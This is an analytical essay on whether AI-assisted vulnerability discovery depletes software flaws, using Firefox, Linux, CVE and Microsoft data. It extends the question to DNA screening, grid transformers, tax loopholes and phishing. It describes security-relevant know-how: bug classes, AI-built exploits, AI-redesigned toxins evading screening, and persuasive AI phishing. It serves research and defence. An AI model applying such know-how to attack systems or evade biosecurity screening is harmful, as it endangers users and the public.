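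Older methods were also still finding bugs. Fuzzing and other techniques that don't use AI models found about 37 of the security bugs Mozilla fixed that April, more than the 20 to 30 it fixed each month in 2025 from all sources.

The flaws were often intricate, but the published examples belong to known kinds. Mozilla released twelve of the reports, and five describe use-after-free errors, one of which had been in Firefox for 20 years. A simpler bug involves tables on web pages. Firefox stores the number of rows a cell covers in a field that can't hold more than 65,535, so it normally caps the number. But a page can give a cell the special value 0, which means "all the remaining rows", and then add more than 65,535 rows. The cap doesn't apply, so the number overflows the field. Fuzzers missed this bug for years, although programmers have known about overflows for decades.

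Mozilla's logs show that the models tried many times, without success, to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript code builds its objects. Outside researchers had previously escaped this way, and Mozilla had responded by freezing the prototypes in the browser's privileged process. The models' failure is good evidence for removing a whole kind of flaw instead of fixing the cases one by one.

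### Whether Firefox's counts have fallen

The figures for later releases are incomplete. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reports 76 vulnerabilities for the late-September release, and News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026) reports 167 security fixes for the October release.

| Period or release | Security fixes |
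|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Late-September release | 76 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 |

Mozilla changed how it counts bugs during this period. In April it grouped 316 bugs found by its own team under three CVE numbers, and it was still grouping such bugs in the advisory for Firefox 151 (Mozilla, 2026). According to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026), it now lists each one separately and has released new versions more often since September. The rise from 76 to 167 may therefore partly reflect the new way of counting. Even so, Firefox 159, released only two weeks after Firefox 158, contained more than five times as many fixes as a typical month in 2025. April may have been the peak, but the counts remain above their earlier level.

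GPT-6 Cyber, a newer security model that OpenAI released to approved defenders in November, also found serious flaws that the earlier searches had missed. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated all 81 high severity.

These finds allow a rough test of Chauvin's estimate that Mythos, along with earlier tools, had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos bugs as high severity. If the 81 were in the same code in April, Mythos's first search found at most 180 of 261, or 69%. Other people's later finds would lower that share. But Mythos's share could also be higher, because Mozilla kept using it after the first search, and some of the 81 may be in newer code or in files Mythos hadn't reviewed. Mozilla wrote in May that it hadn't "bottomed on all the latent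 bugs". For Firefox, 70% looks somewhat high but not absurd.

Chauvin had expected use-after-free errors and race conditions to be harder to find than other severe flaws, and Firefox's later advisories fit that expectation. In Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), nine of the first twenty entries involve use-after-free errors and another five involve out-of-bounds reads or writes. None of the twenty looks like a new kind of flaw, although a few entries give only the flaw's effect, not its cause.

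### The Linux kernel

Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University used older models to find more flaws in the Linux kernel than the *Washington Post* had reported for Mythos in June. He described the work in a keynote at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, and WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reported the results.

| Search | Kernel flaws found |
|---|---|
| Earlier GPT models | about 300 |
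| Claude Mythos | 479 |
| Three GPT models, with workflows similar to those used with Mythos | about 600 |
| The same approach, after training on known flaws | about 1,000 |

Improving the workflow, the steps a model follows from choosing code to confirming a flaw, doubled the team's total. This suggests that much of Mythos's lead over the first attempt came from how people had organised the search. Training on the properties of known flaws then added about 400 more. These are probably of familiar kinds, since a model trained this way will mostly find flaws like those it learned from.

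The report of the talk doesn't give the severity of the 1,000 flaws or how many of them Mythos had also found. Capture–recapture would put the whole stock at about 1,200 if 400 of Mythos's 479 were among the 1,000, but at about 9,600 if only 50 were. If nearly all the extra flaws were minor, Mythos could still have found most of the severe ones.

OpenAI's run gives some of the missing information on severity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 kernel flaws and built working exploits for 948, each of which lets an ordinary user take control of the machine. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of the flaws in public. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) adds that OpenAI sent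 the kernel's developers 304 findings it considered critical.

Suppose two-thirds of those 304, or about 203, were new. If these were the 30% of the kernel's severe flaws that Mythos had missed, Mythos would have found about 473 severe flaws. That is almost all of the 479 flaws reported for it, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them were severe. If Mythos had missed only 20%, it would have found more than 800 severe flaws, well above the 479 reported.

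Chauvin's estimate might still hold for the kernel. Mythos may have reviewed only part of the code, or found many more flaws after June, and the kernel gains new code every few weeks. The estimate also counts flaws that earlier tools had already removed, and fuzzers had found a great many in Linux. But the kernel findings are evidence against the stronger hope that one good search would leave later models with little to find.

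Some of the remaining flaws were very old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes one from 2003 in the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. One client can lock a file under an owner's name of up to 1,024 bytes. When a second client asks for the same lock, the server refuses and includes the owner's name in its reply. The reply can reach 1,056 bytes, but the server writes it into a 112-byte space, so up to 944 bytes overwrite other memory. The attacker chose most of those bytes. This is a buffer overflow, the same basic mistake as in the earlier 16-character example. Because it lasted 23 years, it shows that people can miss a well-understood kind of flaw in some of the most widely used code in the world.

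### Small projects

Depletion should show first in small, heavily audited programs, but curl's developers still had twenty-two flaws to announce in October, months after Mythos had found only one. The security company AISLE used AI to find all twelve flaws that OpenSSL's developers fixed in January 2026, even though OpenSSL had received intense scrutiny since Heartbleed in 2014.

Curl's flaws are also a rough guide to how much might remain elsewhere. The 22 flaws in its roughly 180,000 lines of code come to about 120 per million lines, while OpenAI's 1,724 flaws in the kernel's roughly 40 million lines come to only about 43 per million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because curl's maintainer publishes even minor flaws and much of the kernel consists of drivers for particular hardware. But people have searched curl so thoroughly that one would expect it to have fewer flaws left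 per line than the kernel. The most likely explanation for its higher figure is that searchers have covered the kernel much less thoroughly.

### Duplicate reports

If searchers were close to finding every flaw, they would increasingly report the same ones. Duplicates do seem common. A third of the kernel flaws OpenAI found overlapped with public discussion, and Mozilla had to add a step to its system to filter out bugs it already knew about.

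Kernel maintainers complain more about volume. Netdev's keynote description, *llms and the kernel security process*, refers to "a flood of 'security' bug reports" that has hit the networking code hardest. Risky Bulletin's *Linux kernel discloses 442 CVEs as AI bugpocalypse settles in* reports that 442 kernel flaws, probably found with AI, were published in three days. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, nevertheless supports using AI tools, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

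The overlap of a third is much higher than the 12.7% that Herr and colleagues measured in 2017, but it doesn't show that two-thirds of the work is left. The 2017 figure counts flaws that two parties had reported to a developer, whereas OpenAI's compares one search with everything people were discussing. AI models may also tend to find the same easy flaws, which would produce many duplicates even if the stock were huge.

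Duplicate discoveries are better evidence against Rescorla's doubt that fixing flaws takes much away from attackers. The more often defenders using different tools find the same flaw, the more likely it is that an attacker would have found it too.

### What the totals for 2026 can show

Newly recorded vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the company's research. In September experts projected 96,000 for the year. The French news site Clubic reported that the count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media estimate that about 100,000 more flaws would increase the total ever recorded by 26%.

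Microsoft's monthly fixes rose even more steeply. WeLiveSecurity gives the figures for April to July, and the journalist Brian Krebs reported October's.

| Month in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| April | 169 |
| May | 118 |
| June | 571 |
| July | 622 |
| October | more than 1,400 |

Only 208 of June's 571 flaws were in Microsoft's own products, so the increase there was smaller than the total suggests. But Microsoft is clearly receiving more reports. NCC Group's *postcards from las vegas blackhat usa 2026 and defcon 34* summarises a talk that described nearly exponential growth in the cases Microsoft receives.

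Like the counts from before AI search, these totals depend on both the size of the stock and the effort people put into searching it. The invented figures below show very different ways the monthly count could double from 5,000 to 10,000.

| | Stock | Share found in a month | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Twice as effective a search | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 |
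| Twice as many flaws | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| Half the stock, four times as effective a search | 250,000 | 4% | 10,000 |

In the last row, the count doubles even though defenders have removed half the stock. A rising count is therefore compatible with either rapid depletion or rapid growth of the stock.

Changes in record-keeping also make CVE counts harder to interpret. In April, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three CVE numbers; under its current practice, each bug would have received its own. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to register flaws they find in their own products. Greig notes that a few suppliers, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of the year's disclosures.

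Knowing how many of the flaws are old would help predict how long the surge will last. Defenders can find each old flaw only once, so the supply should eventually run out, but developers could keep adding flaws for as long as they write new code.

There is evidence of both old and new flaws. Earlier searches had missed the old bugs in Firefox and Linux. In the first eight months of 2026, Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software, much of it only a few years old. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 60,000 flaws published in those months. The share of all flaws that are in recent code must be higher, because developers also add new code to older programs. To measure that share, researchers would have to trace each flaw through the version history, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. With 100,000 flaws a year, they would probably need AI.

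### How AI-found flaws differ

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably found with other flaws. It covers January 2025 to August 2026 and uses the group's own risk ratings. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the results. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the low- and medium-risk shares.

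| | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Lets an attacker run code remotely | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Above medium risk | about 3% | about 3% |

AI-found flaws are more serious on average, but only because more of them are medium risk and fewer are low risk. The share above medium risk, where one would expect to find most high-leverage vulnerabilities, is about the same as for other flaws.

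Google's researchers think the difference largely reflects where people use AI. Security teams tend to use AI agents to search infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges, where a flaw is more likely to matter. If so, the table reflects what those teams chose to search, and doesn't show that AI is better than people at spotting serious flaws or that the remaining flaws are minor.

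The records also undercount flaws found by AI. CVE entries have no standard label for them, so AI probably also found some of the flaws in the right-hand column. Cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without registering them.

Some of the finds were high-leverage. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let anyone run commands without logging in. Six groups of attackers were using the flaw within a week of its publication.

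### New uses for known flaws

So far, AI has found few new kinds of software flaw, but it has found new ways to exploit familiar ones. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber's exploits included at least ten previously unknown techniques. Such a technique can turn a flaw that seemed to cause only a crash into a way of taking control, but it doesn't add a flaw to the stock.

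The number of dangerous flaws can rise greatly as models get better at exploiting them. With the same harness, GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948 kernel flaws, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166. This comparison measures the models' ability to exploit flaws, not to find them. If both models worked from the same list, 782 flaws that the earlier model couldn't exploit became exploitable without any change to the kernel. GPT-6 Cyber also showed that 30 Firefox bugs Mozilla already knew about were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

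The total number of vulnerabilities can therefore stay constant while the number of high-leverage ones grows. This is stronger evidence for the growth argument than the rising number of finds. It matters less to defenders who fix everything they find than to those who fix only what looks dangerous. Mozilla assumes that any memory error with certain symptoms could be exploitable and fixes it, usually without building an exploit to check. That policy is sensible if exploitation keeps improving.

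### The lattice results

The best recent example of a new kind of weakness comes from cryptography. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A computer has checked the proofs.

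A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, it is easy to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Nobody knows a fast way to do this when the grid has hundreds of dimensions and is described in an unhelpful way, and lattice encryption relies on that difficulty. Designers often use structured lattices, whose points follow an extra pattern, because the pattern makes keys much smaller, but an attacker may be able to exploit it.

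The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size n, an exponential method might take 2^n steps and a quasi-polynomial one n^(log₂ n), though these formulas are only illustrations and not the algorithm's actual running time. If n is 1,024, the methods take 2^1024 and 2^100 steps. Even 2^100 steps is far too many for any computer, so a theoretical breakthrough of this sort is not necessarily a practical attack.

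The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its initial assessment that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep moving to encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

The attack supports the view that greater capability reveals new vulnerabilities. The weakness is in the scheme's mathematics, so defenders couldn't fix it with an ordinary patch. They would have to replace the scheme everywhere, including on devices that are hard to update.

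The other three papers support the opposite view, because greater capability can also rule out attacks. A security proof in cryptography typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. The proof depends on that belief, which a later discovery could overturn, as the new attack illustrates.

The one attack and three supporting results show that capable AI doesn't only add to the list of possible failures. They don't show that defence is winning three to one, because a single practical attack on a widely used scheme would matter more than many proofs about other schemes.

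### What a test on frozen code would measure

Most of these comparisons change the model, the harness, the money spent and the code being searched all at once. A controlled test would give each model the same version of a program, the same harness and the same budget. Researchers would then run each model repeatedly until further runs turned up almost no new vulnerabilities.

They would need to record five things:

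- how many confirmed flaws each model found, after removing duplicates
- how severe the flaws were, judged by people or tests that don't know which model found them
- how many of each model's finds the others missed
- how many belonged to kinds that earlier models never reported
- how much each further flaw cost.

The most informative number would be how many severe flaws each new model adds. Suppose the weakest of three models finds 100, the next adds 30 and the strongest adds 9. Each step adds three-tenths as many as the one before, and if that continued, the total would level off at about 143. If each model instead found 100 new ones, the total would show no sign of levelling off. Three points can't prove either pattern, because the next model might be a much larger improvement or recognise a new kind of flaw, but they would be more useful than any of the yearly totals.

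Existing tests each do part of this. Galea Curmi and Wilde recorded how much different models' findings overlapped but couldn't count the flaws that all the models missed. *HoF-Bench* measured only how well models recover known flaws. ExploitGym gives models a specified flaw and tests whether they can exploit it; GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities in the kernel, but the fivefold increase it achieved with the same harness was in exploits, not in vulnerabilities found.

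Mozilla could probably run the full test more easily than most. Its harness lets engineers swap models, and Mozilla knows of several hundred flaws in older versions of Firefox that would help measure how much each model misses. But the fixes for many of those flaws are public, and newer models may have been trained on them. To avoid that, Mozilla would have to use flaws it hasn't disclosed, or choose models that finished training before the fixes came out.

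## Whether the software evidence carries over to biology, infrastructure, institutions and people

Mozilla could run repeated searches on identical copies of Firefox, but nobody can do that with a power grid, a tax code or a human population, so the evidence from outside software is mostly individual cases. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested pathogen attacks and social engineering attacks, such as phishing, as cases for future work, but did not analyse either.

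Their four conditions are still a useful guide. In most domains attackers can exploit gaps, and a single success can do real harm. So whether more defence eventually wins depends mainly on whether covering a weak point makes it safe, and whether defenders can cover every one.

### Screening orders for DNA

One weak point in biology is much like a software vulnerability. Researchers who need a gene usually order it from a company that makes DNA, and screening software compares the order with known dangerous sequences, such as those for toxins. AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while preserving its shape and perhaps its function, so screening against known sequences might miss the new version.

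*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether screening software could detect harmful proteins redesigned with AI. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the researchers generated about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, entirely on computers. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. The researchers and the software's makers then built a patch.

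| | Share of variants flagged |
|---|---|
| One screening tool before the patch | about 23% |
| Average after the patch, all variants | 72% |
| Average after the patch, variants more likely to still work | 97% |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the third from the study's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The table compares one tool with an average, so it doesn't show how much any single tool improved. The 97% matters most because it covers the variants likely to still work, and a toxin that no longer works is harmless. But the researchers used computer predictions to judge which variants were likely to work, and the patched tools still missed about 3% of those.

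Microsoft led the project, and its *The Paraphrase Project* calls the discovery the first biological "zero day". Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, imagined screening software that updates itself in the background as Windows does. Building and distributing the patch took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is slow compared with the WordPress repair, but attackers were not racing to exploit the flaw. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins. This is reassuring, but it also means nobody has tested the patch against real attackers.

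The patch helps only if orders are screened, and some companies don't screen at all. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a DNA screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers whose screening software a government agency has verified, but privately funded buyers are exempt. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market.

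Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory add to the difficulty. The policy requires new ones to run only jobs that verified software has approved. It does not cover the many machines already in use, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy. Those older machines resemble internet-connected devices that never receive an update.

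Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second goal applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order.

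A defence with so many gaps would be nearly useless against software attacks, because an attacker can keep trying at little risk. Ordering DNA is riskier because, under the new policy, verified suppliers check who their customers are, and flagged orders go to authorities such as the FBI. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want suppliers and governments to conceal which companies would let an order through. Someone choosing a supplier blindly would then face a 72% chance of being caught on the first attempt. That would deter people who fear arrest, but not Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

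In a follow-up paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that patched screening software still works against today's widely used design tools. They also cite laboratory tests with harmless proteins, which suggest that those tools may not be able to change a protein enough to escape detection and keep it working. But they expect screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

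The underlying problem is that current software looks for resemblance to known threats. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that such software can rule out only those threats and their close variants. A protein that did the same harm but looked quite different would get through. Software that predicts what a sequence does could solve this, but Wittmann and colleagues say that none is ready for use. Until such software is ready, better design tools can keep producing dangerous sequences that are on no list, much as better searchers may keep recognising new software flaws.

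### Patching a human body

DNA screening protects a supply chain but does not make people less susceptible to infection. Gronvall notes that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen, and such pathogens also arise in nature. Defenders would have to make people immune to remove that susceptibility.

COVID-19 shows how long that takes even when things go well. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year, and British regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December. About half the world's population had received a full initial course by the end of 2021, but the Omicron variant was already spreading, and the vaccines were much worse at preventing infection with it.

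As with software, designing the fix took far less time than deploying it. A DNA synthesis company can update its screening software once and cover every later order, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time, and some will refuse it. Immunity also fades, and children are born without it.

A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few close relatives. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) puts the number of distinct respiratory virus strains in the hundreds, and these keep mutating. Even if defenders listed the known strains, they still wouldn't know which would cause the next pandemic. Vaccines make many people much safer, but defenders can't use them to reach saturation because they can't give everyone immunity to every pathogen in advance.

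### Defences that work without knowing the pathogen

Cleaning indoor air doesn't require a list of viruses to defend against. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* notes that most respiratory viruses spread mainly through the air. A filter or an open window removes airborne particles whatever virus they carry.

A standard simple model gives a person's chance of infection as:

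1 − e^(−d)

Here d is the average number of infectious doses the person breathes in. If d is 0.5, the chance of infection is 39%. If twice as much clean air flows through the room, d halves and the chance falls to 22%. With six times the original airflow, it falls to 8%.

The effect of air cleaning on an outbreak depends on how many buildings have it. Suppose each infected person infects three others, 80% of infections happen through shared indoor air, and air cleaning prevents 90% of those where it is installed.

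| Share of buildings with clean air | People infected by each case |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Half | 1.9 |
| All | 0.84 |

The outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which takes clean air in about 93% of buildings. This defence also needs near-complete coverage, but defenders can install it years before anyone identifies the pathogen. Partial coverage still helps, because it slows the outbreak and leaves less for vaccines and masks to do.

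Ultraviolet light could disinfect air without moving it. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* describes far-UVC, light with a wavelength of 222 nanometres that inactivates a wide variety of pathogens but barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes. Lamps can therefore stay on in occupied rooms without causing acute side effects, but this doesn't show that many years of exposure would be safe. *Determinants of Microbial Resistance to Far-UVC 222 nm in Healthcare Pathogens* finds that low doses are enough to inactivate many respiratory viruses, while bacterial spores and biofilms are much harder to destroy. None of these methods does much against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

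Funding for such defences is fairly recent. The US government is spending $150 million on technology for clean indoor air, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). Ransohoff and colleagues run a $500 million fund for air cleaning and for medicines that each prevent many infections. Britain has a £57 million programme to find a medicine that works against any respiratory virus (Highfield, *How Science Works*, 2026).

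Ransohoff and colleagues compare their aim to the way clean water and better medicine made cholera, typhoid and dysentery rare across much of the world within decades. It's a good precedent for blocking a route of infection instead of each disease separately. It also suggests the work could take decades, since equipping buildings, like laying water pipes, requires physical installation.

### A few transformers that take years to replace

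Critical infrastructure has the opposite problem from biology, because its most important weak points may be easy to list but hard to close. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes American infrastructure as too complex, varied and numerous for anyone to defend all of it well. But much of the damage an attacker could do depends on relatively few places.

Large power transformers are the best-known case. They change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, and they stand in substations, often outdoors. In April 2013 attackers fired rifles at the Metcalf substation in California and disabled 17 transformers. Operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. The next year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to a federal analysis, losing nine of the country's 55,000 substations on a hot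 day could cause a blackout from coast to coast. Regulators then required grid owners to identify and protect their most critical substations.

It can take years to replace the equipment on a list that took months to draw up. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers usually build each one for a particular site. In 2024 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, reported that the average wait for a transformer had risen from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks. The wait for the largest transformers was up to 210 weeks, or about four years.

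A wall can protect a transformer from rifle fire, but a spare shortens the blackout whatever destroyed the original. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security tested a transformer built in three lighter parts. Crews moved it from St Louis to Houston, installed it and switched it on in under a week. The design suited only some substations, because the grid uses many combinations of voltages, but the test showed that engineers can remove much of this vulnerability by making transformers easier to replace.

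The four conditions come closer to holding here than in most of biology. Nobody can guard all 55,000 substations, but owners could guard the few whose failure would spread and stock spares for them. The protection would last for decades, as transformers do. Owners would still have to review their choice of substations regularly, because new power lines and demand can make a different one critical.

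### Systems tuned against known shocks

Protecting only the listed points can leave a system vulnerable to failures nobody expected. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle published a theory of such "robust, yet fragile" systems, which they called highly optimised tolerance. They simulated a forest where sparks landed more often in some places than in others, and a designer arranged firebreaks to save as many trees as possible. The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks were common and left large unbroken stands of trees where sparks were rare. These forests lost few trees to the expected fires, but the losses could be enormous if the pattern of sparks changed or a firebreak had a flaw.

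Suppose a forest has a western and an eastern half of 1,000 hectares each, and sparks are 100 times as common in the west. The forester can divide the forest into at most 22 plots, and a fire burns only the plot where it starts. The expected loss is lowest with 20 plots in the west and two in the east.

| Average hectares burned per fire | 20 west, 2 east | 16 west, 6 east | 11 west, 11 east |
|---|---|---|---|
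| Sparks fall as expected | 54 | 64 | 91 |
| Sparks fall equally on both halves | 275 | 115 | 91 |
| Sparks are 100 times as common in the east | 496 | 166 | 91 |

The first design is the best if the forester is right about the sparks and by far the worst if not. An arsonist, unlike lightning, would choose the largest plot and could burn 500 hectares every time. Similarly, a grid owner who spends the whole security budget on the listed substations may make some other part of the grid the best target.

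Not all protection creates fragility, though. Mark Newman, Michelle Girvan and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that designers who also try to avoid ruin can make the largest losses much rarer while giving up little average performance. The design in the middle column illustrates this. When sparks fall as expected, it loses about a sixth more to fire than the first design, but its worst fire burns 167 hectares instead of 500.

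Carlson and Doyle's result comes from a model, so it can't show how fragile any real grid is. But it is a reason to keep some resources for general measures, such as spare equipment and the ability to run parts of the grid separately, even if the list of known threats seems complete.

### Loopholes in tax law and banking

Bruce Schneier extends the idea of a vulnerability to institutions in his book *A Hacker's Mind* (2023). A tax code resembles a program because people enter facts about their income, apply the rules and get a tax bill. A loophole is a vulnerability and a tax-avoidance scheme is an exploit. Accountants who look for loopholes do much the same work as hackers, and legislators write the patches.

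Ireland's attempts to close one famous loophole show how a patch can open another:

1. Before 2015, a company registered in Ireland but managed from somewhere like Bermuda could avoid being resident in Ireland for tax. Multinationals used such companies to collect profits almost tax-free, in a scheme known as the Double Irish.
2. Ireland changed the rule for new companies in 2015 and gave existing ones until the end of 2020. A company registered in Ireland would now be resident there, unless a tax treaty made it resident elsewhere.
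3. Ireland's treaty with Malta did exactly that for companies managed from Malta, which did not tax foreign income they kept outside the country. In 2017 the charity Christian Aid described how companies could use this route, nicknamed the Single Malt.
4. Ireland and Malta agreed in 2018 to close it.

The new rule worked as written, but its exception left a similar route open, as expected from the nearest-unblocked argument. Ireland couldn't simply delete the exception, because its treaties also prevent two countries from taxing the same income. A tax code interacts with those of nearly 200 other countries, so nobody can check all the combinations, and a change in one country's law can create a loophole in another's.

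Governments have also tried to make this whole kind of scheme pointless. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. If a company pays less in one country, another can collect the difference, so the company gains little from moving its profits, whichever route it uses. But the agreement works only if governments apply it, and in June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules.

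The biggest difference from software is political. People who benefit from a loophole in the law can lobby to keep it, whereas nobody at Mozilla benefits from a memory error in Firefox. American fund managers, for example, pay the lower tax rate for investment gains on much of what they earn by managing other people's money. Finding this loophole clearly isn't what holds up closing it, since Congress has known about it for decades and presidents of both parties have promised to end it.

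People may also disagree about whether a loophole is a flaw. In the early 1970s, US law forbade banks to pay interest on current accounts. A Massachusetts savings bank got round the ban with a savings account whose withdrawal slips worked like cheques. Customers liked it, and in 1980 Congress made such accounts legal nationwide. Schneier thinks hacks by the rich and powerful are especially likely to become normal in this way.

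Schneier expects AI to find loopholes much faster than people do, and suggests that legislators could use it to test bills before passing them. This resembles searching code before release. It should help with mistakes that nobody wants, but it won't help with deliberate exceptions. If AI finds hundreds of loopholes a year in existing law, a legislature that takes years to close each one will fall much further behind than most software maintainers.

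### Attacks through persuasion

Saxe argues that fixing every software bug would still leave many serious attacks possible, because many devastating hacks don't exploit a bug. The imagined worm that persuades people to give up their passwords could also take their credit card details and use them to rent computers for more copies of itself. Its spread would depend on the people it reached, the controls on what those people could do, and the computing it could obtain.

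AI can already write persuasive messages. In a 2024 study, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers and measured how many clicked the link.

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with some human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the study can't show whether AI was slightly better or worse than the experts. It does show that researching each target made a big difference and that AI could do this research without help. An expert has to spend time on every target, while an AI system can repeat the work for thousands of people at little extra cost. The models tested are also two years old.

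AI models can also be made more persuasive. In an experiment published in 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by as much as 51%, but also tended to make its claims less accurate. Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from getting their password, so the experiment doesn't measure the danger of fraud. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI-written content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that systematic data on AI scams are still limited.

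Defenders can list common tricks, such as false urgency or a message that seems to come from the boss, but teaching people to resist them is much harder. Grant Ho and colleagues tested phishing training for eight months on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who received training after falling for a simulated phishing email had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received no training.

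Even much better training would leave most organisations exposed, because an attacker may need to fool only one person. If each of 100 employees has a 5% chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Halving each person's risk would lower that only to 92%.

Removing what an attacker can gain from fooling people works better than trying to make them impossible to fool. A security key is a small device that proves who someone is when they log in. Its response works only for the website that requested it, so a response to a fake site is useless on the real one. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that no account takeovers had been confirmed among its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Attackers could presumably still fool those employees, but they no longer got a working login by doing so.

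A security key can't stop someone from willingly sending money. In early 2024 an employee at the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. A company can require a second person to approve such payments. If each approver independently has a 5% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling both is 0.25%. That chance is much higher if both join the same fake call, so the second approver should check the request in another way.

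### Where defenders cannot close the weakness

The domains differ less in whether people can find weak points than in what happens afterwards.

| Domain | Can defenders list the weak points? | Can they close one they find? | How long does it take? | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-run program | Many of them | Yes | Hours to months, longer on neglected machines | Until the code or its use changes |
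| DNA screening | Known sequences and close variants | Yes, for orders that someone screens | Ten months for the 2025 patch, years for wide coverage | Until design tools improve |
| Human bodies | Known pathogens only | Partly, through vaccines | About a year at best, then years to reach people | Immunity fades and pathogens change |
| Power transformers | Yes, the most critical ones | Mostly, with protection and spares | Up to four years for a large unit | Decades, if the grid doesn't change much |
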